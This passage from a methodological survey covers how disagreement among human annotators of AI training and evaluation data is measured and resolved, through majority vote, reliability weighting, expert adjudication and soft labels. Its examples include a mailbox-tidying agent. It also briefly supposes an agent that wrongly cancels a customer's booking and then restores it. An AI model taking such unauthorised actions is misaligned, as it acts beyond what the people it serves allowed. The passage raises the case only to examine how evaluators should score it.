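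Limiting the available labels can also raise agreement artificially. Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026), in *NepPlural*, had three language models classify the outlook behind 300 Nepali comments on migration. When the models had to choose an outlook for every comment, Fleiss' kappa was 0.72, higher than the 0.55 among three native speakers. But the native speakers judged that 116 of the comments expressed no outlook.

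If all ten mailbox annotators say "ask" after the developer adds a rule that "tidy up" never covers deletion, the four who changed their answers may have misunderstood the original instructions or may just be obeying the new rule. Before rewriting the policy, the developer should ask those four whether they think the rule gives the right answer.

To find differences between people, a developer has to follow them across many cases. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the label that annotator *i* gives to case *j* on occasion *t* as

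Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

Here μ_j is the interpretation of the case that annotators share, and δ_ij is how far this annotator's settled reading departs from it. The term β_j is the difficulty of the case for everyone, ρ_i is the annotator's general tendency across cases, and σ_ijt covers passing influences such as tiredness. The function f turns these terms into a label. An annotator who wants agents to check everything has an unusual ρ_i, while one who worries only about shared mailboxes has an unusual δ_ij for this case. If an annotator misses a word, the effect is part of σ_ijt. An unclear rule could affect β_j if it confuses everyone, or δ_ij if each person settles on a different reading, so the terms don't match the four sources of disagreement one to one.

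Chew and colleagues fitted a simpler version of the model to the *VariErr NLI* labels, treating departures from the consensus label as errors. On the scale the model uses for the odds of an error, the standard deviation was 0.74 across items, 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 across rounds of labelling. The odds of an error therefore varied most across items, although four annotators are too few to estimate reliably how much people differ.

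They also suggest having annotators judge whether each other's labels are valid. If everyone rejects labels on the same items, those items are probably difficult. If certain pairs of annotators consistently accept each other's labels and reject other people's, the disagreement more likely reflects different but coherent views.

Stable differences between annotators may reflect different interpretations of a term rather than different values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both will pass a relabelling test because they apply their own interpretation consistently. The developer needs to interview them, or compare how their groups respond to related items, to learn whether they differ in values or in interpretation.

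### How physicians split in HealthBench

The largest relevant set of judgments comes from HealthBench, a test of how well language models respond to health questions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation, a model's response and one of 34 written criteria, and marked the criterion as met or not met. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each a unique combination of conversation, response and criterion.

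The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians labelling at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore a little under 0.4.

Of the seven groups, physicians split most often on context seeking (30.0%), or whether a response asks for information it needs, and emergency referrals (25.8%), or whether it sends the user to urgent care when appropriate. These are the closest medical equivalents to asking for a fact and escalating. Physicians split least often on hedging (19.2%), or how a response expresses uncertainty, so they don't find every kind of caution hard to judge. However, they were checking responses against a written criterion, and might have split differently if asked what the model should have done.

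Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in labels comes from physicians being generally strict or lenient, and how much from some criteria being harder to meet than others. The residual contains all other variation.

| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion (the rubric) | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences between individual physicians account for a small share of the disagreement. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average would pass about 7 percentage points more responses. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading, the overall disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 points.

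Physicians may differ more than the 2.4% suggests, because that figure covers only general leniency. A physician who is strict about emergencies and relaxed about wording could look average overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for physicians applying each criterion differently, these differences accounted for about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion. Some of what looked like a property of the criteria may therefore reflect how particular physicians read particular criteria.

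The residual also includes differences between responses that all the physicians recognise, such as when everyone passes one response and fails another on the same criterion, because the model has no term for the individual case. The 81.8% is therefore not the share of disagreement that remains unexplained. With labels coded as 1 and 0, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, or about 0.11. Subtracting the 0.004 attributed to the physician leaves about 0.106, out of a residual of 0.148. The other 0.042, roughly more than a quarter, comes from differences between cases that the physicians agree about.

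Even the rest of the residual does not show by itself whether disagreement is noise or signal. It could come from slips and changes of mind, or from physicians' settled views about particular cases. Relabelling would separate these, but no physician in the dataset judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that 20% to 40% of the residual could be inconsistency within individual physicians. They base this on a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Diagnosing biopsies is a different task, so the estimate is little more than a guess.

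They follow Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* in using "pattern noise" for the way a particular physician responds to a particular case. The term can be confusing because, if the physician would respond the same way next week for an identifiable reason, the response is signal under the definition used here.

### Missing context and genuine medical uncertainty

The clearest finding is about missing facts. In a separate exercise, physicians had agreed on a tag for some HealthBench conversations. The tag recorded whether there was any uncertainty and whether more information could reduce it. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often physicians disagreed on 8,526 cases from these conversations.

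| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | reference |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing raised the odds of a split 2.55 times, making splits slightly more than twice as common. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, although the interval still allows for a modest effect. A plausible explanation is that physicians can agree that medicine has no answer to a question and that a good response should admit it. When the patient's age or the timing of the symptoms is missing, however, each physician may make a different unstated assumption.

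The comparison does not show that missing facts caused the disagreement, because nobody added the facts and asked the physicians again. Conversations with missing context may differ in other ways, including in the criteria physicians applied to them. Physicians split on 19.2% of cases across the three groups combined, the same rate as for hedging, so the result probably comes from the hedging group alone and may not hold for context seeking or emergency referrals. The tags account for only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

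### Why splits were hard to predict

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases would split annotators. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen split case a higher score than a randomly chosen unanimous one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model based on surface features, such as the length of the response and the proportion of evaluative language in the criterion, reached 0.58. Models that used numerical representations of the full text did slightly worse than chance, at about 0.485.

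A third figure, 0.689, looks better but is partly circular. It comes from using the quality of a response to predict whether physicians will disagree about it, and quality is itself measured by the share of physicians who passed the response. Cases near a 50% pass rate have more room for disagreement by definition.

Disagreement is hard to predict partly because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. Suppose physicians as a whole would divide evenly on 45% of cases and agree on all the others. Two graders would then split on 22.5% of cases, as in HealthBench. But they would agree by chance on the other half of the contested cases, so even a predictor that perfectly separated contested cases from the rest would have an AUC of only about 0.85.

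That doesn't explain an AUC as low as 0.58. Some disagreements may be annotator mistakes, which nothing in the text could predict. Others may depend on how a response fits a criterion, such as whether "see a doctor soon" counts as an emergency referral, and response length doesn't help predict those. The low AUC could reflect noise, signal that these features are too crude to capture, or both. A developer couldn't use these features to send only the contested cases to extra annotators.

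### From crowd truth to human label variation

Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that annotator disagreement "is not noise but signal". They had groups of online annotators identify the relation between two terms in a medical sentence. Everyone agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first treatment for typhus expressed the relation "treats". Annotators split over a sentence saying that antibiotics were scarce and people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. The split reflects how the second sentence only hints that antibiotics treat the disease.

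Aroyo and Welty didn't think all disagreement was useful, because some of it could come from careless annotators. They rated an annotator as low quality if that person consistently disagreed with the crowd and rarely agreed with any other individual. A careful annotator with an unusual but settled view could fail this check. They also found that the pattern of votes became stable only at around 15 annotators per sentence, far more than the three or so in most of the studies on abstention and escalation.

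Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the idea its current name. She defines human label variation as plausible variation in labels, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. She prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Her definition depends on whether a label is defensible, while the one used here depends on whether it would recur. A tired annotator can pick a defensible label for no particular reason and choose the other one the next day. Plank recognises that separating error from signal is unsolved, and asks researchers to publish each annotator's labels so that others can work on it.

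In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (the German word means "an end in itself"), Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that developers should preserve variation in annotators' labels because it represents the range of human values, whether or not this improves a model. They cite research on two preference datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and less than a quarter of this disagreement was pure error. But they concede in an appendix that nobody can yet reliably tell variation from error. This is a problem for their position, because developers who preserve variation will also preserve many mistakes as though they were values.

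The older view that disagreement is a technical fault is still common among researchers. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) call this a "consensus trap" in their review of research from 2020 to 2025.

### What good annotation practice can remove

Kraus and Kroll accept that some disagreement is informative but argue that much is avoidable. They recommend clear and consistent instructions, practice rounds, short tasks and a small pilot study. If annotators disagree in the pilot, the researchers should find out whether the cause is a design mistake, ambiguous instructions or a real difference in judgment before they collect more labels.

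Annotators can be expected to disagree least about things anyone can observe, such as how many times a name appears in a document, where a split almost certainly means that someone miscounted. They can be expected to disagree more on tasks that guidelines can define well but that still leave some ambiguity, such as labelling unclear images, and most on judgments that draw on personal beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. Kraus and Kroll warn against defining such judgments too exhaustively. Deciding whether an agent should ask before deleting a team's mail involves all three, because it depends on whether the deletion is permanent, what "tidy up" covers and how much a mistake matters.

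In Kraus and Kroll's case study, a technology company had to choose between two filters that would stop an assistant from answering controversial questions. On 7,795 questions, the filters agreed little beyond chance (kappa = 0.094). One filter blocked 988 questions that the other let through, while the reverse happened 23 times. Kraus and Kroll took 50 of the questions that only the stricter filter blocked and asked 80 people whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer. The participants resembled the company's users, had practised the task and had passed an attention check.

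Alpha was still only 0.21, so a great deal of disagreement remained despite the study's careful practice. How much disagreement that practice removed is unknown, because there was no careless version of the study for comparison. Annotators leaned towards "yes" on most of the questions, and Kraus and Kroll recommended the stricter filter. That recommendation does not follow from the "yes" answers alone, because a person can think that a question calls for a personal opinion and still want the assistant to answer it.

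### The argument that disagreement is signal

The argument for treating disagreement as signal has three premises: that disagreement recurs, that it depends on the case, the rule or the annotator, and that using it improves some decision.

Researchers often assume, without checking, that annotators would disagree again if they relabelled the same items. For the 184 Nepali comments that expressed an outlook, Fleiss' kappa between the three native speakers was 0.42, and Nyachhyon and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in interpretation rather than noise. They may well be right, but they report no relabelling.

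In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 instances in which someone had rated the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classify 25 of the 44 as answers from people who had no real opinion. However, these instances were all selected for being inconsistent. Among all the pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated, about 80% received ratings less than 15 points apart. Pochampally's students also agreed with themselves more often than with each other. Some disagreement clearly recurs, but the share that does has to be measured for each dataset.

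The second premise is true of many splits, but a label may depend on something that shouldn't matter. Ghafouri and colleagues also compared the harmfulness ratings that the same person gave to differently worded requests with the same meaning. About 17% of these pairs were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a more technical version of it. If wording has this effect every time, the effect meets the definition of signal, but no developer would want a system to learn it.

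Inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out as more people vote. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings could be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer training a system to refuse harmful requests should check how much of the link is an artefact before counting the votes.

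The third premise is the hardest to establish, because the agent has to choose one action and can't partly delete a message to reflect a split among annotators. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about courts, which issue a single binding ruling but publish dissenting opinions. They suggest that AI systems could also record the views that didn't prevail. This would preserve the disagreement, but it wouldn't help the agent decide what to do with the mailbox.

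Knowing the source of a disagreement helps the developer decide how to respond. If four annotators missed a word, the developer should collect their labels again. If they assumed that the team had a copy of its mail, the agent should check for one first. If they read the rule differently, the developer should clarify it. If they consider a mistake less serious than the other six do, no fact or clarification will change their minds, and the developer has to decide whose view the agent should follow or let each team choose. A six-to-four vote doesn't show which of these happened, so the developer needs at least some relabelled cases, a record of what annotators assumed, or enough labels from each person to see a pattern.

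## Majority vote and expert adjudication

Developers usually reduce a split among annotators to a single label before using it, either by counting votes or by letting someone with authority decide. In the shared mailbox case, the majority vote is "ask", and a senior reviewer might well agree. Counting votes treats the four votes for "act" as mistakes, while a reviewer can overrule either side.

### Counting votes

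In a majority vote, several people label each case independently and the developer keeps the most common label. An odd number of annotators prevents ties when there are two possible labels. But if there are four labels, three annotators can each choose a different one, so the developer also needs a rule for cases without a majority.

The usual justification is a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out its assumptions. Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. They are all equally likely to be right, more likely to be right than wrong, and uninfluenced by one another. If each of M voters (an odd number) is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

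P = Σ C(M, k) p^k (1 − p)^(M − k), summed from k = (M + 1)/2 to M

C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of M, so each term is the probability that exactly k of them are right. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78.4% of the time, among five 83.7%, and among nine 90.1%. This accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

If annotators are more often wrong than right, adding votes makes the majority label less accurate. Suppose only 40% of annotators notice the word "permanently", and everyone who misses it says "act". A majority vote among three annotators is then right 35.2% of the time, and a vote among nine only 26.7%.

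A majority vote is also less accurate when the voters make the same mistakes. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combines three automatic classifiers that identify speakers at council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. It was right 87.7% of the time, only one percentage point better than the best classifier, because all three used the same underlying model.

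Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss with nine language models from seven families. The models judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority label of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

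where φ is the average correlation. For nine models this gives about 2.2. Their majority label was right on 72.0% of pairs, against about 94% for independent voters with the same error rates. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

People seem to share fewer errors. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task. But annotators given the same unclear instruction may well misread it the same way, and a larger panel would not correct that.

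Keeping only the majority label also discards the margin, which affects how much confidence the label deserves. Under Condorcet's assumptions, if each annotator is right with probability p and both answers were equally likely beforehand, a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) uses this formula to assess split votes. When p is 0.7, the six-to-four vote on the mailbox is right with probability 0.845. Two annotators who both said "ask" would justify the same confidence, because they also win by two votes.

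### The luck of the draw

The theorem concerns voters who are trying to find a correct answer. The same formula applies when people simply hold different views and nobody is wrong. In that case, p is the share of a large pool who would choose a given label, and the formula gives the chance that a small panel reproduces the pool's majority.

Suppose 60% of the annotator pool would say "ask first" about the mailbox. A randomly drawn panel of three will return "ask" by majority vote if all three members say it (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so the total probability is 0.648.

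| Annotators per case | Panel returns the pool's majority | Panel returns the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |

When the annotator pool is split 60/40 on a case, a majority vote of three or five annotators produces the minority's label about a third of the time. Two separate panels of three would agree on the label only 54% of the time, and a developer would need about 65 annotators per case to recover the pool's majority 95% of the time. Small panels are more reliable on clear cases. If 90% of the pool would say "ask", a panel of three returns that label 97.2% of the time.

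Random labels on close cases also make the training data contradictory. If a developer wrote 20 versions of the mailbox case and gave each to a new panel of three, about 13 would be labeled "ask" and 7 "act". A reward model trained on these majority labels would be trained toward opposite answers on nearly identical cases. Majority labels can also stay the same when opinion shifts, as they mostly did in Pochampally's pairs about unrequested actions.

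Even a panel that never changes can produce labels that don't follow from its own views. Take the rule that an agent must ask before "any destructive step the user has not requested", and three annotators who apply it correctly to what they believe:

| Annotator | Is the step destructive? | Did the user request it? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Ask |
| B | Yes | Yes | Act |
| C | No | No | Act |
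| Majority | Yes | No | Act |

Most annotators think the step is destructive, and most think the user didn't request it, so under the rule the agent should ask. But the majority label is "act". Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise whenever several judges vote on a verdict that depends on more than one finding.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A plain count gives every annotator the same weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights their votes accordingly. Each annotator r has a table of probabilities, π_r[c, y], for giving label y when the true label is c. The probability that case i has true label c is then proportional to

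μ_c × Π_r π_r[c, y_ir]

where μ_c is the share of all cases whose true label is c, y_ir is the label that annotator r gave, and the product runs over everyone who labelled the case.

Nobody knows the true labels at the start, so the procedure usually begins with the majority labels. It estimates each annotator's error rates from them, recalculates the probability of each label from those error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

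The result can overturn a majority. Suppose that one annotator says "ask", two say "act", and the two labels are equally common overall. The first annotator is right 95% of the time on either label, and the others are each right 60% of the time. The weight for "ask" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and the weight for "act" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of "ask" is 0.152/0.170, or about 89%.

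This is an improvement when some annotators are careless. However, the model assumes that each case has one true label, and it estimates each annotator's reliability from how well their labels fit everyone else's. Like Aroyo and Welty's quality check, it can therefore discount a careful annotator with an unusual view, such as someone who believes that agents needn't ask about shared mailboxes.

The model also assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label. When Kohli applied it to the nine language models, accuracy on the main dataset fell from 72.0% to 70.7%. The largest improvement on any of the four datasets was less than one percentage point.

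### STABLEVAL's comparison with majority vote

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, ask whether handling disagreement better makes rankings of AI systems depend less on the choice of annotators. Their method estimates annotators' error rates much as Dawid and Skene do. It then keeps the probability of each level of correctness instead of choosing the most likely one. If a response has a 50% chance of being correct (worth 1 point), a 30% chance of being partly correct (0.5) and a 20% chance of being incorrect (0), it receives 0.65 points. Choosing the most likely level would give it the full point. A system's score is the average over its responses.

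Bonagiri and colleagues ran their main test on MT-Bench, in which 65 annotators had compared responses from six language models. They converted the comparisons into labels for 960 responses, about seven labels each. Annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses. They then repeatedly drew subsets of the annotators and ranked the models again each time. The standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.259 places under majority vote, 0.223 under Dawid and Skene's model and 0.197 under STABLEVAL.

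The difference is consistent with their argument but small in practice. With all annotators included, majority vote and STABLEVAL ranked the six models in the same order. The scores changed more, and one middling model rose from 0.478 to 0.622, which would matter to a developer who required a minimum score before release.

On two other datasets, every method gave perfectly stable rankings, but each dataset had only two systems to rank. On the smallest dataset, with 39 medical summaries and two annotators, STABLEVAL was less stable than majority vote (0.587 against 0.503). Two annotators provide very little information about who is reliable.

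Bonagiri and colleagues also simulated annotators, so that they knew the true labels and could measure errors in the systems' scores. The table gives the mean squared error in thousandths, where lower is better.

| Simulated setting | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 labels per response | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| 5 labels per response | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| 9 labels per response | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
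| 40% of annotators hostile | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |

STABLEVAL is reported to have consistently lower error than majority vote, but its error is higher when each response has three labels. Most of the studies on abstention and escalation have exactly three annotators, so a developer who used STABLEVAL on such data might get less accurate scores than with majority vote. Dawid and Skene's model had the lowest error in every setting shown, which is unsurprising in a simulation where every response has one true label.

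Bonagiri and colleagues describe disagreement as a signal to model, but their method assumes one true label and uses disagreement to estimate how uncertain that label is and how reliable the annotators are. A probability of 0.6 for "ask" would therefore mean that "ask" is probably correct, not that 60% of people want the agent to ask. This difference matters most when judging whether a system should have acted or asked, which none of their datasets covers.

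### Letting an authority decide

Adjudication also starts with independent labels. When annotators disagree on a case, they discuss it until they agree, or a senior annotator or expert chooses the label. Some projects combine adjudication with voting. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risk, three people labelled each item. They were unanimous on 165 items, split two to one on 67 and chose three different labels on 11. Reviewers settled the cases that remained unresolved, and the researchers stored the final labels separately from the annotators' own.

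Expert adjudication assumes that the label should record the adjudicator's reading. It doesn't make the label a better estimate of what most people think. In the mailbox example, an adjudicator drawn at random from the pool would agree with the pool's majority 60% of the time, less often than a panel of three would. The advantage is that one person can apply the same reading to all 20 versions of the case and explain it.

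Kirichenko and colleagues used adjudication to test the language model that detected abstentions in their benchmark. Three of the researchers independently labelled 300 responses as full abstentions, partial abstentions or not abstentions, then discussed every response on which they disagreed and agreed on a label. They used half of the responses to refine the detector and the other half to test it. Adjudication suited this task because the researchers had written the definition of abstention, so they were the right people to decide what it covered. Discussion could also catch slips, such as missing a caveat at the end of a long answer.

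The same procedure would be harder to defend for deciding whether a system *should* abstain. For a set of moral dilemmas in the benchmark, Kirichenko and colleagues count abstention as appropriate whenever the right choice is ambiguous. But someone might reasonably want an assistant to give a view on a hard dilemma, and a consensus among three researchers would not by itself show that this person was mistaken.

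Many labels can change depending on who has the final say. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), a study of what influences an agent's choice of action, outside annotators redid 2,400 labels that the researchers had assigned. Majority vote settled all but six, which the researchers adjudicated. The resulting labels matched the researchers' originals only 78.9% of the time, and the main analysis used the originals.

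### When one label is the right aim

A single answer is useful because the team needs to know what to expect from the agent. If the agent asks before permanently deleting something one day and deletes without asking the next, in the same circumstances, nobody can safely delegate to it.

Someone also has to be accountable for the rule behind a label. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models help professionals breach their codes of ethics, and ties every verdict to a particular clause. A critic who thinks a verdict is wrong can take it to the body that wrote the clause, but would have nobody to question if the label rested on the votes of ten anonymous annotators.

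Consistency and accountability are better arguments for a written rule than for a majority vote. Counting votes case by case produces contradictory labels on close cases, and no one has chosen the overall result. A developer who wants these qualities should decide on a rule and then ask annotators to apply it.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, the instructions state one view, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied the instructions or that the instructions are inadequate. In descriptive annotation, developers ask people what they themselves believe, as in a survey. Differences between the answers are part of the result, so reducing the answers to a majority label defeats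 the purpose of collecting them.

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
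| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators told to apply a short definition disagreed as much as those asked for their personal opinions, and the two groups showed no systematic difference in which posts they disagreed about. Only detailed guidelines increased agreement. This could also explain much of the disagreement in Pochampally's study, where the students worked from short definitions. However, hate speech annotation is a different task, and Aroyo and Welty found that more precise guidelines can raise agreement without improving the labels.

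Röttger and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate but warn against failing to choose between them. A developer who gives annotators a vague rule and then takes a majority vote ends up with labels that reflect neither the range of annotators' opinions nor a consistent policy.

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) proposes that a case should have a single reference answer only if the policy and the facts determine it. Instructions that require agents to ask before permanently deleting shared messages meet this condition. If the instructions mention only "destructive steps the user has not requested" and leave "tidy up" undefined, someone has to decide what "tidy up" authorises before any label can count as correct.

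### Adjudication as policymaking

In practice, whoever adjudicates the split often makes that decision. Suppose a senior annotator reviews the mailbox case and chooses "ask". The dataset now has a single label, and its documentation may record only that an expert resolved disagreements. But the annotator has also decided that a request to tidy up doesn't authorise permanent deletion. That decision affects how often the trained system asks users questions, and the people responsible for the product may never learn that anyone made it.

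*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) gives a way to recognise such decisions. The paper compares annotators to judges, who have discretion when the law doesn't settle a case. If at least one relevant principle favours a response and none opposes it, the annotator has nothing to decide. If the principles conflict, or none favours any response, the annotator's choice gives some of them priority. In the mailbox case, saving the user's time conflicts with protecting the team's messages, so the adjudicator is choosing which takes priority, not merely correcting an error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), the paper on Annotator Policy Models, also observes that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means making a choice about values.

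In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two annotators read 120 episodes in which customer-service agents could change airline or shop records. One annotator was Im, and the other was a colleague who had not helped to design the study. At first they agreed in only 65.0% of episodes on whether the agent had complied with the written policy. After meeting to discuss the criteria, they labelled compliance again and agreed in 74.2%, but kappa was still only 0.306.

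At that meeting, they decided that an episode was compliant if its final state complied, even if the agent had made mistakes and corrected them. Under this criterion, an agent that wrongly cancels a booking and then restores it has followed the policy. An airline might accept that, or it might object to any unauthorised cancellation. The choice of criterion determines whether developers should count a temporary unauthorised action as a failure.

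The annotators then adjudicated the 62 episodes on which they disagreed about compliance, whether the agent had handled the task correctly, or whether it was right to change the records. Every episode received a final label, with 83 marked compliant and 37 not. Someone who saw only those totals wouldn't know how much the annotators had disagreed. Im avoids this problem by reporting the criterion, keeping the original labels, and recording a written justification for each adjudicated label.

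Removing difficult cases can also hide a policy question. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation, adjudicators look for a stable reading of the policy instead of automatically following the majority. They confirm the annotation, revise it, or remove the case, for example when they can't resolve an ambiguity in the policy. Removing these cases keeps arbitrary labels out of the test, but a system can then score well without being tested on cases where its instructions are unclear.

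A logged adjudication can work like a legal precedent, which is the best reply to these concerns. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), a guide to annotating Chinese court decisions, tells annotators to settle routine disagreements by discussion and record their reasons. Disagreements about core concepts go to the project lead or an expert and are recorded in a file of difficult issues. In the mailbox case, an entry could give the facts, the six-to-four vote, the ruling that "tidy up" doesn't cover permanent deletion of shared messages, the reason for the ruling, and the name of the person who decided. Annotators who meet a similar case could follow the ruling or explain why their case is different.

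For a log to have this effect, annotators have to be able to find the relevant entry, and someone has to relabel earlier cases that conflict with it. The people responsible for the system's policy also need to read the log and have the power to overturn rulings, because a senior annotator may be well placed to judge whether someone missed the word "permanently" but has no special authority over how much risk a team should accept with its mail. If the product's owners later decide that users should face fewer questions, they can use the entry to find which ruling to reverse and which labels depend on it.

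## Soft labels that keep the share of votes

A developer can keep the four votes for "act" by using the vote share as the training target. The soft label for the mailbox case is 0.6 for "ask" and 0.4 for "act", instead of the majority label's 1 and 0. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this approach on the grounds that majority labels force a model to express false confidence about cases people find ambiguous.

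### Why the prediction settles at the vote share

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gives little probability to the labels in its training data. If p is the share of annotators who said "ask" and q is the model's predicted probability of "ask", the loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope is

dL/dq = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the sign of the slope depends only on q − p. The loss falls while q is below p and rises once q is above it, so the minimum is at q = p. For the mailbox case, the loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which has its minimum of about 0.673 at q = 0.6. A model that has learned the majority label and predicts 0.99 has a loss of about 1.85, nearly all of it from the four votes for "act". With the majority label as the target, p is 1 and the loss is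 −ln q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

The developer doesn't have to calculate the share. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares soft-label training with a method that draws one annotator's vote at random for each case on each pass through the data. Individual training steps are noisier with random draws, but on average they push the model in the same direction as soft-label training does. Training on every annotator's vote as a separate example therefore also teaches the model the share.

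In practice, a model gives similar predictions for similar cases, so q settles near their average target. Suppose a new panel labels each of the 20 versions of the mailbox case, and 60% of the pool from which the panels are drawn would say "ask". If the model can't distinguish the versions, majority labels from panels of three will train it towards a probability of about 0.65, and majority labels from panels of eleven towards about 0.75. Larger panels exaggerate the majority more. The average vote share stays at 0.6 whatever the panel size.

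### How little three or five votes reveal

The vote share for a single case is a poor estimate of opinion in the wider pool. Three annotators can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If 60% of the pool would say "ask", a panel of three will still be unanimous 28% of the time. The table shows 95% intervals for the pool share given different votes, calculated with Wilson's method.

| Votes for "ask" | Vote share | 95% interval for the pool |
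|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 21% to 94% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

This noise averages out when a model trains on many similar cases, but it remains a problem when a developer needs the share for a single case, for example to decide whether a test item is contested.

Smoothing makes the estimates less extreme. A Beta prior does this by adding imaginary votes: with α imaginary votes for "ask" and β for "act", k real votes for "ask" out of n give an estimate of

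(k + α) / (n + α + β)

With one imaginary vote on each side, three out of three becomes 0.8 instead of 1, and two out of three becomes 0.6, while 60 out of 100 barely changes. The developer can set the balance of the imaginary votes from the average share across the dataset, and their number from how much the shares vary between cases. *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) groups similar cases and replaces each case's vote share with that of its group.

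The same paper cites evidence that three to ten annotators are enough to find the most common label, but describes those numbers as far too small for estimating the whole distribution. In *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017), random samples of 15 to 20 labels came close, on average, to the distribution from about 1,000 crowd workers, which is similar to Aroyo and Welty's figure of around 15. The right number also depends on the purpose. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the point at which extra annotators stop helping can be different for matching the distribution than for ranking cases by uncertainty.

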